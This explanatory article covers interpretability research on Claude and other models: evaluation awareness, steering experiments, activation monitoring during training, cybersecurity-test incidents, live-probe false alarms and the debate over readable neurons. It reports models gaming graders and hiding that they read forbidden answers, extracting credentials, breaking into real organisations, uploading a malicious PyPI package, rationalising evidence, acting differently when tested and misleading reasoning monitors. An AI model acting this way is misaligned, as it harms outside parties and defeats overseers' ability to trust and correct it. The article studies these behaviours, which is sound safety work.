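The other tool was an activation verbaliser, an earlier version of the model trained to describe a single activation in words, much like the first half of a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). The researchers applied it at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. They graded the descriptions for signs that the model took the situation to be a test.

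Researchers used both tools on automated audits, in which another AI model puts Claude in situations meant to elicit misbehaviour. They first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, which Claude mostly did not verbalise.

Astral Codex Ten attributes its range of 8 to 17% to a linear probe, but Anthropic used the verbaliser to identify the unverbalised awareness counted in the card's figures. The range fits those figures, since 7.6% rounds to 8% and adding the ambiguous turns makes 17%. Anthropic found the probe "somewhat noisy" and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's results, and used it mainly to pick out examples on which both tools agreed. For this, it flagged the turns with the top 5% of probe scores. This cut-off flags the same share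 of turns however aware the model is, so it can't be used to estimate how common awareness is.

The percentage also depends on the unit counted. An audit can contain several separate conversations, and 28.7% of those conversations contained some unverbalised awareness. Most complete audits also contained some, although some of these audits ended with a debriefing that discussed the evaluation openly.

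As a control, the researchers applied the same method to 465 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, showed unverbalised awareness. If the verbaliser produced false positives at that rate in the audits, they would account for very little of the 7.6%. But the false-positive rate could be higher in the audits, because they involved more dramatic situations than everyday programming.

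In one audit, Claude played a shopping assistant on a criminal marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. Claude refused and wrote about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, without suggesting that the request might be fake. The verbaliser, however, described the conversation as a safety evaluation. The refusal was correct, but it is weaker evidence of how Claude would treat a real buyer than it appears from the transcript alone.

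### What happened without the awareness

Anthropic suppressed awareness in an earlier version of the model to find out whether it affected behaviour. The researchers derived three directions from pairs of prompts. The first contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasted monitored and unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. They steered the model away from each direction at every layer, about as strongly as they could without producing garbled answers. For comparison, they steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

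When steering suppressed Claude's awareness of being tested, it mentioned tests less often and behaved somewhat worse. The largest change was that it cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. It was also slightly more willing to follow harmful instructions from businesses deploying it. Average deception scores rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Suppression had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

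Suppressing representations related to testing removed some of the model's good behaviour in the audits, but most of it remained. The audits therefore probably made the model look slightly safer than it was, especially against misuse.

The true effect could be larger than the measured one, because the steering may have left some awareness in place. It could also be smaller, because the steering may have removed something useful besides awareness. A request for uranium looks like a test partly because it is so obviously dangerous, so a direction that represents "this looks like a test" could overlap with one that represents "this looks suspicious". Weakening the representation of suspicion would make Claude more compliant even if it behaved identically in tests and real use. Steering with irrelevant directions controls for the disturbance that any steering causes, but not for this overlap.

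### Signs of rule-breaking

Anthropic also monitored the model's activations during training. Researchers listed concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), and found the sparse autoencoder features that matched them. They regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

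In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer's files for its scoring criteria. In another, a fault in the training environment had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally, as in emergent misalignment.

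The activations added more to the textual evidence in some cases than in others. On one task, the model was not allowed to read database records that contained the answer. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing this. It also widened the margin of error around its answer to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning already revealed the concealment, saying that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The internal evidence also showed that no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the initial breach was an accident.

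On another task, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of script, but it used them anyway and added an unused line to its program declaring that it had used none. Its text never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser, which was applied to its activations, described the line as a trick to mislead one. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did. In a similar case, the verbaliser found thoughts about a grader at about 10% of tokens, while the sparse autoencoder showed none. The researchers trusted the verbaliser because its descriptions were persistent, and suspected that the autoencoder lacked the relevant feature.

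An "unsafe" feature can be active whether or not a model is about to do something unsafe. When a model lacked a credential it needed, it tried to extract one from the memory of a running program. Steering away from a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped this, because the model no longer considered the idea. Moderate steering towards the feature also made such attempts much less frequent, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and its wrongness, so an alarm based on it could go off when the model is deciding to behave well.

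Steering models with emotion vectors has had mixed effects. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, however, steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model more likely to delete files or overwrite work without permission, because it deliberated less before acting. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect.

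The researchers had less success explaining how training had produced these habits. A feature's effect often changed during training, so they couldn't attribute a change in behaviour to the feature becoming more or less active. In some cases they found the cause by running an ordinary text search of the training data for commands typical of the unwanted behaviour.

### Later Claude models

In the alignment summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card, from June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated awareness that these were transgressions. Anthropic also reports significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded, some of which the model did not verbalise.

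By November, Anthropic was giving each audit a score for test awareness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the scoring method in the system card. An AI investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a second model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect test awareness to a concrete choice the model made.

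| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for test awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 7.6% figure for Mythos Preview and the later 43% figure measure different things, so they don't show that awareness has risen. The first is a share of turns. The second is a share of whole transcripts, which have many chances to show awareness, and it counts only transcripts where the awareness is linked to a choice.

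The comparison among the four later models is more informative, and for the newest models, their own statements support it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

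cheema's main criticism is that the new card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. The criticism is fair. A score of 6 or more sounds like a finding about causes, but it comes from a model's reading of internal readouts, which is correlational. A suppression experiment like the one on Mythos Preview would be better evidence. Without one, 43% could mean that nearly half of the audits are misleading, or that Claude often notices a test and behaves much as it would have anyway.

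Internal evidence informs Anthropic's overall judgement alongside monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from its own staff's use, and outside testing. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the company's August assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

### What Claude represented when it attacked real systems

Anthropic has also used internal evidence to investigate security incidents during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, known as capture-the-flag exercises, Claude had to break into a target computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real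 organisations. Anthropic attributed them mostly to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew much of that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic therefore examined whether Claude's internal state matched its words in the new assessment.

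In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude described the environment as simulated throughout.

Two tools suggested that Claude may have had unexpressed doubts about whether the environment was simulated. The template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word, showed words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. NLA descriptions indicated a real environment for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Claude explicitly called it simulated. The nearby text did not contain the word "real" or question the simulation,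 so the NLA was not just repeating that text.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. The difference in hedging words is small. NLA descriptions also contain invented details, and the meaning of "real" in them can be unclear. Claude once wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA description referred to a real Stripe page. The word "real" could reflect a hidden belief about the internet, or only that the page looked and worked like Stripe's.

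The researchers also asked Claude, at many points in the transcript, whether it was causing real harm. In 4% of its 2,430 denials, the NLA repeatedly described Claude as rationalising, for instance by "building a justification for continuing". But Claude was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may simply summarise the text.

The main conclusions came from the transcript and from experiments that reran parts of it. Claude's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. When separate copies of the same model received each piece of evidence on its own, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the evidence as real, but interpreted it differently during the task.

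The researchers then edited the evidence at the point where Claude was about to commit to uploading the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Claude acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but Claude went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. Claude stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

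These experiments support Anthropic's two main findings, that Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and that it was reckless. Neither finding depends on what the activations represented. The internal evidence is relevant to whether Claude's stated belief was sincere, but doesn't settle it.

In another incident, an unreleased research model tested whether its internet connection was real, wrongly decided that it had reached a replica of the whole internet, and attacked unrelated companies. Anthropic investigated whether the model had knowingly rationalised the evidence. NLA descriptions suggested rationalisation at one point in the original run, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Elsewhere in that run, the tools found no sign that it secretly believed its surroundings were real. In follow-up questioning, the model gave 210 answers in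 which it said it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task. The NLA consistently indicated rationalisation in only ten of these (less than 5%), but in none of the answers in which the model stopped, which makes the signal more credible.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company, so there was little need to search for a hidden belief. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company's name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. Reruns supported this explanation. Making the company look more real hardly changed Claude's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which it interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%. An explicit note from the user reduced it to zero. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth and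 only from the model's reasoning and answers.

Anthropic ranks its own methods in the same order. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about reruns and interpretability. This ranking can still make sense after the July mistake, because internal readouts also need interpretation and there are fewer established ways to check that interpretation. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees.

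A fifth incident is still unexplained. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. This time the model had internet access by design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said at the end of August that an in-depth analysis was under way, but Anthropic left the incident out of its September assessment and promised to cover it later. Anthropic did run a simulated test that included behaviours from this and the other incidents. In that test, Mythos 5 was much more likely than Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to publish malicious packages, attack outside services or try to deceive people reviewing its code. This result shows the model's tendencies but not what it represented internally during the institute's test.

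### When written reasoning becomes less useful

Developers have mostly monitored reasoning models by reading their chains of thought. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read only text will miss more of it.

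Even extensive written reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read chains of thought after the event would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A probe that reads activations would not have to rely on the model's written reasoning, but the weak results from Mythos 5 suggest that it would be hard to build a reliable probe for whether the model represents its environment as real.

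OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also studied potentially useful internal signals, but neither study assessed a model awaiting release. OpenAI observed the early warning from its toxic persona feature in copies of GPT-4o that it had deliberately mistrained, and Google DeepMind compared probes with features on the open-weight Gemma 2. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire goes further by covering models in training. Anthropic's system cards, by contrast, report internal evidence about specific models it was about to release, including evidence that made its own tests look less reliable.

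### Audits and live alarms

Most of the checks described here are offline audits, in which researchers run slow tools on collected transcripts and have time to investigate whatever they find. A live monitor has to assess a conversation while it is happening, and may interrupt it. Linear probes suit live monitoring because the model produces the activations anyway and scoring them takes little extra compute. An NLA has to generate a paragraph about each activation, which would take far too much time and compute for every token of every conversation.

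Live monitors also face the problem that serious misconduct is rare. Let *p* be the share of conversations with misconduct, *s* the share of those that a probe catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that set it off by mistake. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

P(misconduct | alarm) = *s·p* / (*s·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*))

Suppose misconduct occurs in one conversation in 100,000 and the probe catches 95% of cases. Ten million conversations would then contain 100 cases, and the probe would catch 95 of them.

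| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |

A probe that correctly classifies 99% of harmless conversations would therefore raise more than a thousand false alarms for each correct one. Even if it raised one-hundredth as many false alarms, more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

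Ordinary test scores can conceal how often a probe raises false alarms. Google DeepMind's linear probe scored above 0.999 at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, but that score is not a false-alarm rate. The test set of unfamiliar prompts contained 3,850 prompts, too few to measure an error that occurs once in 10,000. False-alarm rates also change with the kind of conversation, as Anthropic warned about its 0.3% control figure.

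A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the first probe has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a slower model reviews every alarm, keeping 95% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones. About 90 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, few enough for people to read. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and the second adds little if the same persuasive reasoning misleads both.

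Anthropic's search for further incidents used this approach offline, on text instead of activations. A first scan looked for signs of internet access in about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The first scan was meant to be broad, and most internet access is harmless, so a flag on a transcript without an incident was not necessarily an error. The scan flagged 2.3 million transcripts for each incident, which is acceptable in an offline audit because a false alarm only uses computing time.

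In live use, a false alarm can interrupt someone's legitimate work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with more cautious cybersecurity safeguards than it eventually wanted, while it worked to reduce their false alarms. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Developers can also tolerate more false alarms if they respond with something milder than a block, such as a closer check by another model.

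Using the alarms in training carries a different risk. Astral Codex Ten explains that if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a concept, and the concept helps the model earn rewards, training may teach the network to store the concept where the probe doesn't detect it. The behaviour would then continue without triggering the alarm. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring of Mythos Preview had exposed, but never used feature activations directly as a training signal.

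## Whether neurons are easier to read than was thought

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that they had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata had helped to establish the view he was disputing. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced superposition with an example from a vision network, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model.

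He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic examples of tangled neurons. In his view, a neuron usually starts from one idea and branches into related ones, and flawed network designs and weak tools account for most of the remaining confusion. He concludes that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read twice

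The best-known neuron that responds to more than one concept is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and is active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The older explanation was superposition, meaning that the network had packed two unrelated concepts into one neuron, and later neurons could distinguish them by also using the activity of other neurons. The pairing would then be arbitrary, since cats could just as easily have shared a neuron with bananas, and it would reveal nothing about how the network represents cats or cars.

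Cammarata went back to the images that activated the neuron and, in a passage that thezvi quotes, asked what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape. On this reading, the neuron detects only that shape, and a later neuron could combine it with fur to detect a cat, or with headlights to detect a car.

The two readings imply different responses to other images. A V-shape neuron should respond to pointed things that are neither cats nor cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The Hindustan Times adds that it is active for pool tables but not for a snail's shell or a Dobermann's face. The flames and pool tables are the best evidence for the V-shape reading, since a fox looks rather like a cat. Someone who believed in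 packing could add both to the list of things the neuron stores, but would have had no reason to predict them.

The other classic example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

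### How one neuron acquires several meanings

Cammarata calls his alternative to superposition recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one pattern begins to detect related patterns, and then patterns related to those. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would struggle to connect "iy" with "do it yourself".

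Some neurons in InceptionV1 remained hard to interpret, especially in its last layer, where researchers had understood almost none. Cammarata blames the model's design. Engineers have since found better ways to arrange the layers so that deep ones learn properly. Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with these improvements, on the same data and at the same size, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

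He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where the large ones had several for particular kinds of car, but they did not mix unrelated things. Of the vision results, this one most directly challenges superposition, under which a network with less room should have more unrelated mixtures. The toy network with twenty concepts and five numbers did start to overlap them, but its concepts were independent of one another, so it had no related ones to merge, whereas real images contain many.

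In language models too, poor tools can make a neuron that responds to one thing appear to respond to several. thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that was active on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" again.

Cammarata expects understanding to compound, because each neuron that researchers explain narrows the possible explanations for the neurons connected to it. He suggests that this approach may be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that suggestion highly speculative. He presents the whole essay as an informal working hypothesis.

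### What a "neuron pole" is

Cammarata's main figure for language models counts neuron poles instead of neurons. Many modern language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights:

a = σ(g) · u, where g = W_gate · x and u = W_up · x

Here x is the list of numbers entering the neuron's layer, and a is the neuron's activation. The function σ turns clearly negative totals into roughly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so g determines whether the neuron is active. The other total, u, can be positive or negative.

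| g | u | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | about 12 | Adds the neuron's pattern |
| 4 | −3 | about −12 | Subtracts the neuron's pattern |
| −4 | 3 | about 0 | Almost none |

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also treat each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. They show that at high activations the positive feature responds to the direction W_up + W_gate and the negative feature to W_up − W_gate. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so what activates one feature can be unrelated to what activates the other.

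Counting poles makes a network look easier to read than counting neurons does. A neuron that was positive for chess and negative for soup would respond to two unrelated topics, but each of its poles would be clean. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles. Counting poles is still reasonable, because the sign of a recorded activation shows which pole is active.

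### Four percentages that do not make a trend

| Network | Share | What counted | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | about 1.7% | Neurons that passed the project's most generous test | The model's 307,200 neurons |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | about 70% | Neurons with one main meaning | 500 neurons chosen at random |
| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | about 90% | Poles with one main job | Preliminary audits |
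| Modified InceptionV1, in 2026 | 99–100% | Neurons that are easy to interpret | The last layer |

GPT-2 XL had the same weights in 2023 as in 2026, so the rise in the table from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from better tools and a different standard. The 2023 project had a language model describe each neuron and then predict its activations from the description, which is a harder test than having one main meaning. How the judges decided what counts as one meaning matters far more to the 70% figure than random sampling, which adds an uncertainty of only about four percentage points either way with 500 neurons.

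The next step, from 70% to 90%, is between different models, and the 90% is for poles rather than neurons. The last figure comes from a single layer of a vision network. thezvi makes the same complaint about comparing 1.7% with 90%.

Even the 90% depends on the auditors' thresholds. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2 to 4%. Neurons have more meanings if weak activations are counted. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines. When he looked closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He puts little weight on any single score, and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

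Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar dependence on activation strength in Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model. They tested how easily a judge could match a passage to the right neuron or feature. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the passages that activated them most, but noticeably worse on passages drawn from the whole range of activations.

### Who decides that a label is right

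Reactions to the essay depended partly on profession. Evžen Wybitul, quoted by thezvi, observed that people at OpenAI who do not work on interpretability were ecstatic, while researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, were calling the essay "fine". OpenAI had reportedly tried to buy Goodfire that summer, and Gao had led a rival approach to legible networks, so both groups had some stake in the matter. thezvi takes a middle position, treating the essay as important evidence about how networks form concepts but not as a sign that interpretability will soon be solved.

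Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", IBTimes UK reports. He thought Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at examples, because an ingenious person can find something in common in almost any list. Dean Ball, who writes the blog Hyperdimensional, imagines a neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. Ball uses it to show that a seemingly random list could reflect a single concept in the model, but the example also shows how a plausible pattern could mislead a reader. The "Made in Italy" explanation would be credible only if the neuron also responded to Italian scooters and ignored German sports cars.

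The V-shape label has passed a few tests of this kind, though it isn't perfect. Someone who had only the label might well have wrongly expected the neuron to respond to a Dobermann's muzzle, which is hardly round. The 70% and 90% figures are based on judgements by Cammarata, his colleagues and their AI tools, and the researchers had a theory that favoured finding one meaning. The figures would be more convincing if they came from independent judges who did not know the theory.

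Goodfire published the promised companion paper on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They test written descriptions by using them to detect when a neuron is active, simulate its activations and produce new inputs for it, among other tasks. This is a better standard than whether a description sounds right. They also compare neurons with random directions, which is a useful control because other measures have given high scores to partly random dictionaries.

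Cammarata had written that models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results, and that the companion paper would cover one of them, Kimi K3, in more detail. Another Goodfire paper, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), cites the companion paper for evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and specifies that the descriptions predict strong activations. That model has about 35 billion parameters, so evidence from it is weak support for the claim about models with trillions.

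### Clear parts and hidden combinations

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might each look harmless but could together be part of a plot for world domination. The number of possible combinations supports his concern, since GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups.

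The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2 to 4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles, which a safety audit also has to account for.

Cammarata proposes to go beyond individual neurons. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he describes neurons as "control flow", important for what they let through the network and what they hold back. He expects a broad idea such as deception to consist of many smaller mechanisms that researchers can identify only by mapping the network. This answers Nanda in principle, since a complete map would include the combinations, but nobody has such a map for a large model.

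Shilov and colleagues show how far an automated search for combinations has got. They ran ten million prompts through the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B and scored each MLP neuron's influence on the most likely next token:

influence = |h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of that token. They connected neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups they call communities.

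One community of six neurons, spread over six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice is "essential". Switching off the community changes this to "crucial". Across many prompts ending in "an", switching off the six neurons changed the probability of the normal top choice by an average of 0.42. When the researchers switched off every other neuron in those layers, except four that are active on a large share of all prompts, the probability changed by only 0.08.

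The six neurons partly duplicate one another. With the rest of those layers switched off, removing any one of the six made almost no difference, but removing three particular ones together did serious damage. An auditor who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. This supports Nanda, but the experiment also shows that researchers can find some combinations without knowing in advance what to look for.

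Coverage is still low. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled communities. On 3.3% of prompts, a single community accounted for twelve or more layers. The method covers only the last token of each prompt and leaves out attention. Most of what it found is also simple. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42.3% of the communities the researchers classified, while retrieval and computation made up 3.7%. Small groups of neurons could explain a larger share of behaviour than these figures show, because the search misses groups that its data or clustering do not reveal.

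### Tests outside Goodfire

Other researchers had begun to reconsider neurons before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons can be as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features. According to Shilov and colleagues, the comparison used circuits for subject-verb agreement.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of the features closely matched a single neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the later layers of most of these models, such features accounted for around half or more of all feature activations. They were also more likely than the others to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder. Much of what is reliable in a transcoder may therefore already be present in the network's neurons.

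Transcoders kept an advantage for very specific concepts. When the researchers looked for 1,500 particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. Few features matched neurons in early layers, perhaps because neurons there are more polysemantic.

The closest thing to an outside check on the essay is Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from Anthropic's fellowship programme on 23 November. It examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is a typical polysemantic neuron, but in both cases its output is the same push towards the word "John".

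In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata's general view but does not replicate his 90% figure. A neuron could contribute one concept on some prompts and an unrelated one on others without ever contributing both at once.

Neurons were also useful in practice. In a second part on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their inputs and outputs, without training a detector. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The detection result resembles Google DeepMind's finding about sparse autoencoders, but neurons don't need a second network.

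Other evidence suggests that individual neurons are hard to read. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a fixed number of neurons can be active at once, which makes them specialise. It reports that when an ordinary dense layer was trained to imitate one of the specialised layers, each dense neuron overlapped about 150 of the specialised ones. This shows that neurons can mix many functions when a dense layer has to reproduce many specialised ones. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, whose dense layers learn from text rather than by copying a sparse layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes individual neurons as often polysemantic and treats features as the more expressive unit.

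Clean neurons would not eliminate all overlap, because their outputs would still share the crowded residual stream. Cammarata's evidence addresses whether the network groups unrelated things in a neuron, but it doesn't show how much the neurons' outputs interfere once they are added together.

### Training models with fewer connections

In November 2025 OpenAI had tried another way to make neurons easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained new networks with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Cammarata, by contrast, looks for order in ordinary networks, where even a neuron with a clear meaning may have thousands of connections to trace, a problem that good labels can't solve.

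The researchers then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task did not need. One task was to close a piece of text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit that remained, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuit shows how attention finds the right place, which standard attribution graphs leave out. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

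Setting weights to zero also makes a model less capable. Larger models balanced capability and legibility better, but the team struggled to keep circuits legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of the size of GPT-3. The researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar capability, which would make it too expensive for a commercial chatbot. The team also reported preliminary work on linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, which might eventually help explain models that people use.

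Neither approach has yet produced published results of this kind on Claude or ChatGPT. The neuron studies cover open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and older research models, and OpenAI's sparse circuits come from small models it trained for the purpose. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI could give its researchers the access they need to test Cammarata's claims on a closed production model.

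## Why understanding is judged to lag behind capability

Nobody has a complete map of a large production model, and developers keep releasing more capable ones. The best-known account of why this matters is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thought interpretability was behind.

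### Amodei's argument

Amodei points out that developers do not write the procedures a model learns, so they cannot say precisely why it chooses one word over another. He compares training to growing a plant, where the gardener provides water, light and a trellis but does not decide the exact shape.

He traces several dangers to this ignorance. Developers cannot rule out behaviour they cannot predict. They can question a model or watch it work, but a deceptive model would mislead them. They can find jailbreaks only by trying them, whereas seeing enough of a model's internals might let them block jailbreaks systematically and check what dangerous knowledge the model has. He also thinks opacity has polarised the debate about whether AI might seek power, because nobody can catch a model thinking about doing so and people have only theoretical arguments to accept or dismiss.

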